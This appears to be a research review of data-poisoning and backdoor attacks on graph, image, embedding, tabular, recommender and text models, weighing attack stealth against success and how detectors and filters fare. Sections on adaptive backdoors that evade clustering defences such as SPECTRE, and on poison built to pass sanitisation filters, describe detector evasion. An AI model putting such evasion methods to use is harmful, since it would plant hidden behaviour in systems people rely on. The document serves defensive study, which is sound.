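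Part of this advantage may come from a difference in scale. HideNSeek is an AUROC, so false edges that are indistinguishable from genuine ones score 0.5, whereas a perfectly hidden attack scores zero on a KS test. A fall in HideNSeek from 0.9 to 0.5 means the attack has become completely hidden, but it counts as a reduction of only 44%. Subtracting 0.5 from HideNSeek before calculating the areas would make the comparison fairer.

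The curves also describe a restricted attacker, who can delay the most revealing edges but can't replace them, because both orders use the same false edges and end with the same graph. Jo and colleagues chose this design because generating a new attack for every budget took too long. They also ran the stricter test, with four times as many candidates, on HideNSeek. Its score again fell by less than those of the older measures, though the difference in scale also affects this comparison.

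The same approach works for features. One older rule allows an attacker to add a word to a paper only if that word often appears alongside words the paper already contains. Jo and colleagues turned this rule into a score and compared it with an autoencoder that learns, from the attacked data alone, which words fit each paper. They used two attacks on Cora's features at four strengths:

| Attack | AUROC, word co-occurrence | AUROC, autoencoder |
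|---|---|---|
| RWCS | 0.52–0.63 | 0.77–0.94 |
| Metattack | 0.72–0.77 | 0.94 |

The autoencoder detects RWCS's changes fairly well, and very well at the higher strengths. An experimenter who relied on the co-occurrence score would instead conclude that RWCS is nearly undetectable.

### What a small stealth cost can mean

If a stealth requirement barely lowers attack success, the attack may be easy to hide, or the detection test may be easy to pass. For example, ordinary GTA on Cora already passes the KS test on degree, so requiring it to pass would not lower its attack success. That result would not show how much success GTA would lose if it had to get past edge pruning.

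Weak measures can also make defences look better than they are. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers under loose constraints take shortcuts, such as connecting very dissimilar nodes, so a simple similarity check appears robust only because the shortcut is easy to spot. They define an attack as unnoticeable if it shifts the graph's distribution of homophily by no more than a set amount, but they propose using similarity-based defences as "external examiners", counting an attack as hidden if it still works against them.

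A weak attack causes the opposite error. If the attacker searches badly under the stealth constraint, the measured loss in attack success will be too large, as may have happened when Yang and colleagues combined two stealth goals on Cora.

### The missing original

All the before-and-after tests need a copy of the graph from before the attack. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) object in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* that this makes little sense for poisoning, because a defender who has the clean graph can train on it, and one who doesn't can't make the comparison. Images are different because a person can often see that a picture looks wrong without having seen the original.

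They add that even a successful test would be of limited use, because a defender who learns that the degree distribution has changed still doesn't know which nodes or edges to remove. They recommend judging unnoticeability from the defender's point of view, and cite GNNGuard's use of feature dissimilarity as something a defender can act on. Their benchmark imposes only basic limits on the attacker, such as the number of injected nodes and the range of their features, because more elaborate rules could become obsolete as defences improve.

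A platform might have an older copy of its network that it trusts. Comparing that copy with the current network helps mainly by narrowing the search to new accounts and connections. A difference between the two isn't evidence of an attack, because genuine users also open accounts and make friends.

The objection applies only to the comparison tests. Edge pruning, outlier detection, LEO and the comparison of triggers with one another all work on the poisoned graph alone. Yang and colleagues likewise assume that the defender sees only the poisoned graph and doesn't know the target nodes, the triggers or the target label. In such studies, only the researchers need the original graph, to check the detector's output. In HideNSeek, for example, the defender could run LEO, but only someone who knows the original edges could calculate the AUROC.

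Without an original, a detector may learn to treat some of the poison as normal, and the defender has to set a threshold without knowing how genuine data would score. PRAETORIAN, for example, acts only when enough suspicious nodes share a label. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest number of nodes that keeps false alarms on clean data below a set limit, and checking it again if the data change. A defender with no trusted data couldn't follow that advice.

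### One attack, one defence, two results

Even when two studies use the same attack, defence and graph, their results may differ widely. The table extends the earlier comparison on Cora to four graphs. It shows GTA before and after edge pruning, as measured by Dai and colleagues against a GCN and by Yang and colleagues:

| Graph | ASR, Dai | Clean accuracy, Dai | ASR, Yang | Clean accuracy, Yang |
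|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.9% → 17.7% | 82.7% → 83.6% | 97.9% → 58.4% | 75.9% → 72.1% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% → 28.8% | 85.2% → 85.1% | 94.5% → 74.4% | 82.1% → 81.5% |
| Flickr | 99.9% → 0% | 45.0% → 41.7% | 100% → 0% | 42.6% → 40.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.2% → 0.1% | 65.8% → 64.0% | 93.7% → 0% | 62.7% → 38.5% |

The choice of GNN is unlikely to explain the gap on Cora, because Dai and colleagues found success rates between 16.6% and 18.6% after pruning for all three designs they tested.

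A likelier reason is that Yang and colleagues prune only during training. In the running example, if the attacker added a fake account months after training, the platform would not remove the edge to it.

Results for outlier detection fit this explanation. Zhang and Dai applied it to new nodes as well as during training, and it stopped UGBA completely on Cora and Pubmed. Yang and colleagues applied it only during training, and UGBA still succeeded on 57.4% of targets on Cora and 52.3% on Pubmed.

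Other settings also differ, so neither comparison isolates the cause. Yang and colleagues tuned each attack to be strong before applying the defences. Their version of GTA lowered clean accuracy on Cora much more than Dai and colleagues' version did, which suggests that its triggers had more influence on the model. They also tuned the defences on validation data, whereas Dai and colleagues set the pruning threshold to remove about 10% of edges. To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter would use the same poisoned graph and threshold to compare four conditions: no pruning, pruning only during training, pruning only after training, and pruning at both stages.

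The agreement on OGB-arxiv is also less reassuring than it looks. Attack success fell to about zero in both studies, but in the study by Yang and colleagues, clean accuracy fell by 24 points too. That model may have failed to respond to the trigger simply because it no longer worked properly.

The benchmark's version of Cora has 302 continuous features per paper instead of the usual 1,433 yes-or-no features, and it leaves out duplicate papers. Although both graphs are called Cora, a cosine threshold chosen for one has no clear meaning on the other.

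### What a sound report contains

The baseline should be the same attack with only the stealth constraint removed, retuned and run on the same targets with the same budget. Reporting the baseline's score on the detectability measure also helps, since a constraint that the baseline already meets can't reduce the attack's success. Studies should also break down results by how well connected the targets are. Zheng and colleagues sort test nodes into three levels of difficulty, whose nodes average 1.5, 3.0 and 5.2 edges in their version of Cora.

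The report should give the success rate for both versions of the attack with and without the defence, together with clean accuracy. It should also state whether the defence runs during training, afterwards or both, and give the triggers' success rate against a model trained on clean data.

Detectability should be measured with several detectors, because an attacker can tailor an attack to a single one. Zheng and colleagues warn that adding constraints to evade one defence may make an attack less effective against others, so they test each attack against many. Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of the best defence, which is useful to a defender who can choose well, and the average accuracy over all models, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know what the platform uses. The detectors should also test different properties, since UGBA passes a similarity check but fails an outlier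 check.

False alarms matter more as attacks get smaller. Suppose an attack adds about 106 false edges to Cora's 5,278 genuine ones, an increase of 2%. A detector that catches 80% of the false edges and wrongly flags 15% of the genuine ones would flag about 85 false and 792 genuine edges. It might have an AUROC near 0.9, yet nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong. A report should therefore include runs on unattacked graphs, preferably ones with unusual but genuine groups. Yang and colleagues shifted the features of a whole community in Cora by up to eight standard deviations, and their defence raised no false alarms.

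The attacker in these tests should know the defence. Zheng and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* calls adaptive attacks essential for realistic estimates. When part of a model has discrete steps that block gradient-based search, the paper's attacks replace that part with a smooth version that gives the same output on every real graph. The same approach could work for a detector with a fixed cut-off. Jo and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no gradients. They generate more candidates than necessary and keep the least suspicious.

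Finally, the tests should include heterophilous graphs. On Squirrel, cosine similarity finds false edges no better than guessing, so meeting a cosine threshold doesn't show that an attack is stealthy. Experiments there need a detector that uses link patterns or learns which nodes tend to connect, and should measure how much attack success falls when the attack has to evade that detector.

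## Does the trade-off hold for image and embedding backdoors?

The trade-off holds more clearly inside the trained model than in the images themselves. An attacker who can poison enough data can often use a trigger that people barely notice and still succeed almost as often. Hiding from someone who examines the model is harder, and the attacks that do it best usually succeed less often. In some cases an attacker can become less detectable without reducing the attack's success, sometimes because the original trigger was stronger than it needed to be.

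### Similarity without edges

Images aren't linked to each other as graph nodes are, so a defender can't compare an image with its neighbours but can still check how closely it resembles genuine data in general. In-distribution graph triggers, such as DPGBA's, are designed to pass this kind of check.

An image backdoor may be detectable in three places: the pixels, the network's representations, and its weights. The pixels show how much the trigger changes a picture, but measuring that change, like running the before-and-after tests on graphs, requires the original, which a defender seldom has. A trained network also turns each picture into a representation, the list of numbers in one of its later layers, and poisoned pictures may have unusual representations. The network's weights may also be unusual, for example if a small part of the network responds only to the trigger.

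### Why poisoned images cluster

Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". To fit those labels, the network must weight the mark more heavily than everything in the picture that suggests a plane. The marked planes and the real birds then get the same label for different reasons, and their representations tend to form two separate groups, a tendency called latent separability.

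Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use it to find poisoned pictures. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and collects the representations $r_i$ of all pictures with a given label. The defender then finds the direction $v$ in which these vary most around their average $\bar{r}$, and scores each picture by

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

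A defender who expects at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the images to be poisoned removes the share $1.5\varepsilon$ with the highest scores, repeats this for every label and retrains.

Suppose 95 genuine birds have representations around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and five marked planes lie near (12, 0). The average of all 100 is (0.6, 0), and the planes make the first coordinate vary most. Each plane scores about 130, while a bird two standard deviations from the centre scores at most 7. If the planes were near (2, 0) instead, they would score about 3.6 along the first coordinate, and five or six genuine birds would score higher.

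Tran and colleagues prove that the method works when the average genuine and poisoned representations, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance in any direction within either group. The formula requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart at 5% poisoning and about 24 at 1%, which is why a few poisoned pictures are harder to find than many. The method can still work with smaller gaps.

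On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Tran and colleagues marked pictures with a single coloured pixel, an X or an L. The same test failed on raw pixels because genuine pictures vary too much. When applied to representations, it usually removed nearly all the poisoned pictures and brought attack success close to that of a clean network.

Their results also show a small trade-off between success and stealth. In the runs with 250 poisoned pictures, the weakest backdoor succeeded 74.2% of the time, and the defence missed 57 of its pictures. The defence missed 24 pictures for a backdoor with 83.3% success. When success was at least 95%, it usually missed none and never more than five. A weakly learned trigger evidently changes the network's representations less. The missed pictures didn't help the attacker much, since even with 57 left, the backdoor succeeded 2.0% of the time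 after retraining.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each label's representations into two groups. The method returns two groups even on clean data, so the defender must check whether one is poisoned. Clean data tend to split roughly in half, so a very small group is suspicious. The defender can also calculate a silhouette score, which is near 1 for two distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In the paper's tests, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 worked. A slower check is to retrain the network without one group, then use it to classify that group. If the new network classifies most of the removed "bird" images as planes, for example, the group is probably poisoned.

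Activation clustering and spectral signatures can both miss subtle attacks. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activation clustering separates clean and poisoned images poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10, although spectral signatures detected such triggers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned but had no visible trigger or false label. The defender knew which class was poisoned and removed 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of the removed images were poisoned.

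### How far attackers can reduce the separation

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker who controls only the training data can prevent the clustering. Their attacks add the trigger to some extra images but keep their correct labels. The trigger alone then no longer determines the label, so the network has to learn to combine it with the rest of the image. This weakens the backdoor, so the attacker uses faint or partial triggers during training and the full trigger afterwards.

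They applied this idea to Blend, which overlays a faint second image, and to BadNets, which adds a patch. Each attack on CIFAR-10 used 150 falsely labelled pictures, 0.3% of the training data. SPECTRE is a stronger successor to spectral signatures.

| Attack | Silhouette score | ASR, undefended | Poisoned pictures SPECTRE removed | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
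| Adaptive patch | 0.09 | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Blend | 0.26 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive blend | 0.11 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Hiding appears to lower attack success by about two points for the patch and 12 for the blended image. The patch figure is probably too low, because the adaptive version uses two patches at test time. The adaptive attacks also alter two to three times as many pictures in total, counting the correctly labelled ones.

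A cleaner comparison varies only the number of correctly labelled pictures in the adaptive blend attack:

| Correctly labelled pictures with the trigger | ASR, undefended | Poisoned pictures SPECTRE removed | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

The trade-off holds up to 200 pictures. The attacker gives up 15 points of attack success when there is no defense, but escapes SPECTRE completely. Beyond 200, success keeps falling without any further gain against SPECTRE.

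The attack in the first row uses weakened, varied triggers in training but no correctly labelled pictures. Without a defence, it succeeds 89.0% of the time, the same as ordinary Blend, but SPECTRE removes 67.3% of the poisoned pictures instead of 96.4%. Ordinary Blend therefore used a stronger training trigger than it needed, which fits Flynn and colleagues' finding that a conspicuous training trigger can be counterproductive.

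The attacks by Qi and colleagues left some separation between poisoned and genuine representations, which a linear classifier could find when it was told which samples were poisoned. The attacks also became much easier to detect when they used 1,000 falsely labelled pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues count latent separability among the assumptions that an attacker can break if they know which type of defence to expect. The results from Qi and colleagues support that view for small attacks.

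### Ten attacks measured in three places

An attack that is hard to detect in one place can be easy to detect in another. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks in pixels, representations and weights, using four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette) and three network designs. Their main comparison covers 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate on ResNet18, a common image network.

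The table gives each attack's average footprint, ranked against the other attacks on the same dataset from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). Only the first five attacks are limited to poisoning data.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | Pixels | Representations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Overlaid image | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
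| Adaptive patch | Patches | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive blend | Overlaid image | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Coarser colours | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grond | Optimised pattern | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
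| DFBA | Patch | Weights | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

A different attack has the smallest footprint in each place: BppAttack in pixels, the adaptive patch in representations and Grond in weights. Each was designed to hide in the place where it ranks first. Grond is the most balanced, but its pixel footprint is only slightly below the middle of the range.

Measures of the same place correlate moderately on average, with Spearman coefficients of 0.66 for pixels, 0.57 for representations and 0.27 for weights. For measures of different places, the average is −0.11 between pixels and representations, −0.24 between pixels and weights, and 0.35 between representations and weights. The negative figures suggest that attackers who hide a trigger from view concentrate it more inside the network, but the evidence is weak. The 76 results come from only ten attacks, and when Tajalli and colleagues allowed for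 this, the plausible range for the correlation between pixels and weights was −0.41 to 0.07.

The choice of measure matters even when comparing only pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, the total pixel change for BadNets is about a seventeenth of that for Blend, but its largest change to any single pixel value is four times as large, because its patch alters a few pixels drastically.

DFBA shows a similar problem in the weights. It runs the whole backdoor through one channel, or filter, in each layer. On CIFAR-10, it scores 413 on a measure of how strongly channels react to the trigger, while no other attack exceeds 15. But it ranks as less conspicuous than BadNets on TUP, which also considers each channel's influence on the output, because TUP averages over the final convolutional layer and this hides a backdoor that occupies one channel.

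A backdoor can also change the weights in a way that makes a network's score suspiciously low. On CIFAR-10, a clean network scored 6.1 on a weight-based estimate of how sensitive its most sensitive channel is, while networks backdoored with Grond scored 3.2 to 3.6. A defender who knew the normal range might investigate a score that low.

### Do quieter backdoors succeed less?

Tajalli and colleagues found almost no trade-off between stealth and attack success when stealth is measured by changes to pixels. BppAttack and DFBA change images the least and can still succeed close to 100% of the time. BppAttack changes colour values by no more than about 2% of their range, yet with 5% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded on 98.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images, compared with nearly 100% for BadNets.

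The same experiments suggest that a less visible trigger may still require more poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, BppAttack succeeded 4.7% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 94.0% for BadNets. The gap at that rate was much smaller on CIFAR-100, at 88.0% against 99.8%. Results also depended on the network. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, BppAttack succeeded 3.5% of the time and BadNets 100%. An attacker can therefore make the trigger faint without losing much success only if they can poison enough data and the network can learn such a trigger.

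The attacks that leave the smallest traces in representations or weights succeed less often. The adaptive patch on Tiny-ImageNet left the smallest trace in representations and succeeded 41.6% of the time. The two smallest traces in weights both came from Grond on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 76.6% and 92.9% of the time in those cases.

Part of this pattern may come from failed backdoors, which leave little to detect, just as an injected node that changes no prediction has no influence to measure. Success was below 60% in 15 of the 76 results. Excluding those didn't change which attack was stealthiest in each place, although it left only two of the adaptive patch's eight results. On CIFAR-10, where the adaptive patch did work, 13 of 15 training runs reached at least 80% success.

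WaNet provides a closer comparison because only the random seed changed between runs. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The two runs with weaker backdoors had TUP scores of 5.5 and 6.6, while the other three scored between 8.9 and 9.6, so the more successful backdoors also had larger footprints.

Some attacks seem to escape the trade-off, but only when stealth is measured by silhouette score. With 0.3% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time with a silhouette score of about zero. The adaptive patch scored 0.05 and succeeded 92.2% of the time, close to Blend's 94.8%, although Blend scored 0.28. But the three attacks hardly differ on a second measure, which is how far the trigger shifts representations in the directions that best separate them. Narcissus scored 1.90, the adaptive patch 1.91 and Blend 2.08.

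This is probably because the silhouette score uses the poisoned training images, while the second measure uses triggered test images. Both stealthy attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at test time. A defender who checks only the training data would miss what a check on incoming images might find. Graph defences that stop running after training have a similar weakness.

These comparisons don't show how many points of attack success are lost to stealth, because the ten attacks also differ in many other ways. Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on two of the datasets. Defences tended to work best against attacks that left large traces where the defence looks, and no single defence's results were a good guide to an attack's overall stealth.

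### Embeddings shared between companies

In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different facts about the same people train a model together without sharing the raw data. An insurer might work with a maker of fitness trackers and a health centre. Each partner's model turns its records on an applicant into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the insurer's model makes a prediction from all the embeddings. A dishonest partner can send altered embeddings during training to plant a backdoor, then send them again after training to get an applicant approved. Like the creator of an injected node, this attacker can choose the numbers directly.

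Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, tested nine such attacks on six datasets. They scored how normal an embedding looks from $r$, the largest absolute value in it:

$$S = \min\big(1, \; 2(1 - F(r))\big)$$

$F(r)$ is the share of training embeddings whose largest value is $r$ or less. An embedding at or below the median scores 1, and one at the 99th percentile scores 0.02.

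Even this simple score detected the attacks that worked. Its AUROC for separating altered embeddings from genuine ones approached 1.0 when attack success was high and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 when success was below 20%. The insurer can run the check without knowing the correct predictions, because a version without labels gave almost the same AUROC values (correlation 0.98).

Two of the attacks, BackSplitVFL and VILLAIN, limit their embeddings to avoid detection, but the limits are too loose. BackSplitVFL keeps the trigger within the largest values found in clean embeddings. If most clean embeddings peak between 1 and 3 and a single outlier reaches 10, an attacker who always sends a 10 stays within the limit but exceeds the 99th percentile every time. BackSplitVFL succeeded on 72% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and was easy to detect.

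VILLAIN mostly failed. Its best success rate, 55%, came from a dataset with two classes. Zhao and colleagues include inputs that already belong to the target class when they calculate this rate, so a trigger that did nothing would score about 50% on that dataset. For the same reason, a success rate below 20% is likely only on datasets with many classes, so comparing successful and failed attacks partly means comparing datasets.

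The results show a strong trade-off among existing attacks, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could be both effective and hidden. Testing that would require training an attack to keep $S$ high and then running a detector that also examines direction. Unlike cosine similarity, which measures only direction, the score measures only size, so an attacker could keep every value within the ordinary range and still choose an unusual combination of them.

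### Trigger size in a driving model

A trigger can also be larger than it needs to be. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), Kalra, Datta and colleagues trained models to play a car-racing game by copying an expert's actions. They placed a red square in the corner of 5% of the frames in which the expert accelerated, about 2.3% of all frames, and left the recorded actions unchanged. They measured how often the square made the model accelerate.

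They varied the square from a single pixel to the full 96×96 frame. The effect levelled off at about 5×5 pixels, or 0.3% of the frame. A 25×25 square covers 25 times that area and worked no better, so an attacker could use the smaller square without weakening the attack. With 20% of the acceleration frames poisoned, the effect levelled off between 5×5 and 10×10.

Changing the trigger's appearance did make it less effective. The 3×3-pixel red square made the model accelerate in 96.5% of frames, and a patch of grey noise the same size did so in 80.4%, compared with 30.8% with no patch. The noise patch came close to full control only when 20% to 25% of the acceleration frames were poisoned, four to five times as many. Kalra and colleagues assume that noise is harder to notice than solid red but ran no detector, so they did not measure the gain in stealth.

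The loss was larger when they measured the effect on driving. They let the attacker show the trigger 100 times, when the model had very high confidence in an action other than accelerating. The red square lowered the average game score from 833 to −4,732, and the noise patch lowered it from 858 to 577. The red square's average is imprecise, with a standard error of 1,179, but the difference between the two triggers is far greater than the 16-point gap in control suggests.

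## Does the trade-off hold for tables, recommendations and text?

The trade-off holds for tables and, less clearly, for recommendations, but for text it can almost disappear. Its size depends on whether the filter penalizes something the attack needs. A filter on unusual labels forces an attacker to poison many more rows of a table. A filter that compares a passage with the question it answers may not weaken the attack at all, because the passage has to resemble the question to have any effect.

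### Many small errors or a few large ones

A regression model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, from a row of a table. The simplest one predicts the average of its training labels for every row. If an attacker supplies a share $p$ of the labels and sets each one $r$ standard deviations too high, the prediction rises by $pr$ standard deviations.

To raise the average by half a standard deviation, the attacker needs 5% of the labels at $r = 10$, or 25% at $r = 2$. A filter that removes labels more than two standard deviations from the average therefore means the attacker needs five times as many labels, but it doesn't rule out the attack.

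Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, write the attacker's choice as a single objective. The attacker picks the poisoned rows $D_p$ that maximise

$$\alpha \, L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) - (1 - \alpha) \, R(D_p)$$

Here $w^*$ is the model trained on the poisoned table, $L$ is its error on clean validation data, and $R$ is the risk of detection. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values give more weight to stealth. The two terms can differ greatly in size, so the attack rescales both. Without rescaling, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.6 was enough to turn the poisoned rows from obvious outliers into ordinary-looking points.

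The risk term compares the poisoned rows with two copies of the clean model, one shifted up by a standard deviation of its errors ($w_+$) and one shifted down by the same amount ($w_-$):

$$R(D_p) = L(D_p, w_+) \cdot L(D_p, w_-)$$

For a single row whose label is $r$ standard deviations from the clean prediction, this is proportional to $(r^2 - 1)^2$, which equals 64 at $r = 3$, 1 at $r = 0$ and 0 at $r = 1$. The row that scores as safest therefore has a slightly wrong label. This stops the attacker from settling on harmless rows, but it also means that $R$ isn't a probability of detection, and that an attack can still do some damage at the stealthiest setting. $R$ also ignores whether the row's features are unusual, so a loan with an implausible borrower and a nearly correct interest rate would score as safe.

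### Defences that make things worse

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on four tables, with up to 45% of the training rows poisoned:

| Table | Training rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 |

The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence. Without a defence, error rose with $\alpha$ on all four tables, so stealth reduced the damage.

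They then added three defences. TRIM repeatedly retrains the model on the rows it fits best, Huber regression limits the influence of large errors, and SEVER removes rows that have an unusually large effect on the model during training. Against the most damaging attack ($\alpha = 1$), some defences helped, but only while less than about 15% of the rows were poisoned. Against the stealthiest ($\alpha = 0.1$), most made the model less accurate than it was with no defence. Small neural networks gave similar results on the two tables where they were tried.

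This failure comes partly from the defences' settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences to reject 40% of the rows regardless of the attack. In a table of 1,000 rows with 50 poisoned, this setting discards at least 350 genuine rows. A defender who expected less poison would reject fewer rows and might lose less accuracy.

A stealthy attack may also do less harm than a blatant one even when a defence makes its effect worse. Suppose the blatant attack raises error to 0.30 and a defence halves that to 0.15, while the stealthy attack raises error to 0.10 and the same defence increases that by 20%. The defended model's error is then 0.12 under the stealthy attack, which is lower than the 0.15 under the blatant one. Comparing the two attacks therefore requires the defended model's error under each, not just the percentage by which the defence changes it.

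Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which predicts each row's label, estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and rejects rows whose labels lie too far from the prediction relative to the uncertainty. Poisoned rows that are inconsistent with the genuine data increase the estimated uncertainty, so BayesClean accepts a wider range of labels as the poisoned share grows. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned rows when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number, while BayesClean still worked at 30%. On the real tables, BayesClean beat most other defences once more than 20% to 30% of the rows were poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted rows, also did well, except on Boston house prices.

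BayesClean doesn't require an estimate of the poisoned share, but in the experiments it rejected labels more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. If genuine errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, this threshold would discard about 62% of the genuine rows.

### A limit on what filtered poison can do

Testing a few attacks can't rule out a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated a limit on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter. They studied models that sort items into two classes, with an attacker who can add mislabelled items. If $F$ is the set of items the filter accepts and $\epsilon$ is the number of poisoned items divided by the number of clean ones, the limit is

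$$\min_\theta \Big[ \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \Big]$$

The left-hand term is the model's average loss on the $n$ clean items in $D_c$. The right-hand term is $\epsilon$ times its loss on the worst item the filter would accept. With a clean loss of 0.05 and 3% poison, the limit is 0.08 if the worst acceptable item has a loss of 1, and 0.35 if it has a loss of 10. The limit is approximate because it assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter removes few useful items.

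Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filters. The sphere filter removes items too far from the average of their labelled class. The slab filter also removes distant items, but it measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, the direction that best distinguishes the classes.

These filters work when the classes are far apart. If the class averages are 10 apart and the filter accepts items within 2 of their class average, an item falsely labelled A must look much more like A than like B to pass. If the averages are 1 apart, the same filter can accept an item labelled A that lies beyond the average of B.

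Text is hard to protect in this way because it has many features. Suppose a review has 10,000 word features, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical genuine review then lies √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10 from its class average, so the sphere must have a radius of about 10 even if the class averages are only 1 apart. An attacker can move a poisoned review that whole distance by changing only a few influential words, because the slab filter restricts movement in just one direction out of thousands.

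The results fit this explanation. The table gives error rates on new data after the strongest attacks tested:

| Data | Poison | No attack | Filter knows the true averages | Filter estimates them from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | Not tested |

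For the two image sets, the calculated limits on error were 7% and 10% when the filter used the true averages, which no real defender knows. When the filter had to estimate them, a large attack could shift the averages and turn the slab, so that the filter accepted items it should have removed. The image sets stayed safe with estimated averages as long as the attacker added 5% poison or less. A filter fitted to untrusted data can therefore restrict a small attacker considerably but do very little against a large one.

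### Attacks built to pass five filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to pass five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of items in each class. Two were versions of the sphere and slab filters. The other three removed, respectively, items the model fits badly, items far from their nearest neighbours, and items outside the data's main directions of variation.

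None of the earlier attacks tested got past these filters. With 3% poison, the new attacks raised error from 3% to 24% on the Enron dataset of spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. They barely changed the error on the handwritten digits.

An attack can pass the nearest-neighbour filter without becoming less effective, because it doesn't need its poisoned items to be isolated. The filter assumes that poison is isolated, so it scores each item by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker against a linear model of this kind needs only two distinct poisoned items, one for each class, repeated many times. On Enron, 3% poison is about 124 emails, so each copy has dozens of near-identical neighbours and scores as normal. A check for duplicates would easily find the copies, much as it would find near-identical trigger nodes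 on graphs.

The sphere filter was essential, since without a limit on distance an attacker can change the model almost at will. Koh and colleagues measured the slab filter's effect by running one of their attacks with and without it. With 1% poison on the dog and fish photos, error reached 8% without the slab filter and 5% with it. On Enron, the filter based on poor fit also reduced the error the attack caused by a few points. Removing the other two filters would not have made the attack stronger.

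As on graphs, a weak search makes stealth appear to reduce attack success more than it does. On Enron, an older version of the same attack never pushed error above 10% under the same limits, while the improved version reached more than 20%.

### Why fake customers face the same problem

A recommender system suggests products partly by finding users with similar histories. To promote a product, an attacker opens fake accounts that buy it together with items the intended customers like. Suppose 100 genuine users bought a pair of headphones and one of them also bought the attacker's cable. If ten fake accounts buy both, the share of headphone buyers who also bought the cable rises from 1% to 10%. Fake accounts that don't buy the cable would look more ordinary, but they wouldn't promote it.

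*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured promotion and detection together. Its attack first looks for an item that is easy to promote to the targeted users, like the headphones, then uses fake accounts to link that item to the product the attacker really wants to promote. The paper calls the first item a "trigger item", but "bridge item" is clearer because nobody has to present it later to activate a backdoor.

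The attack used ten fake accounts and was tested on Amazon book purchases by 21,965 users. The table shows the share of targeted users whose top 20 recommendations included the promoted book. The detector scores each account by how often its items appear together across the whole dataset.

| Attack | Fake accounts with both items | Users shown the book | Detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | – | 0.31% | 0.60 |
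| IndirectAD | 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 |
| IndirectAD | 70% | 0.55% | 0.67 |
| IndirectAD | 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 |
| IndirectAD | 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 |

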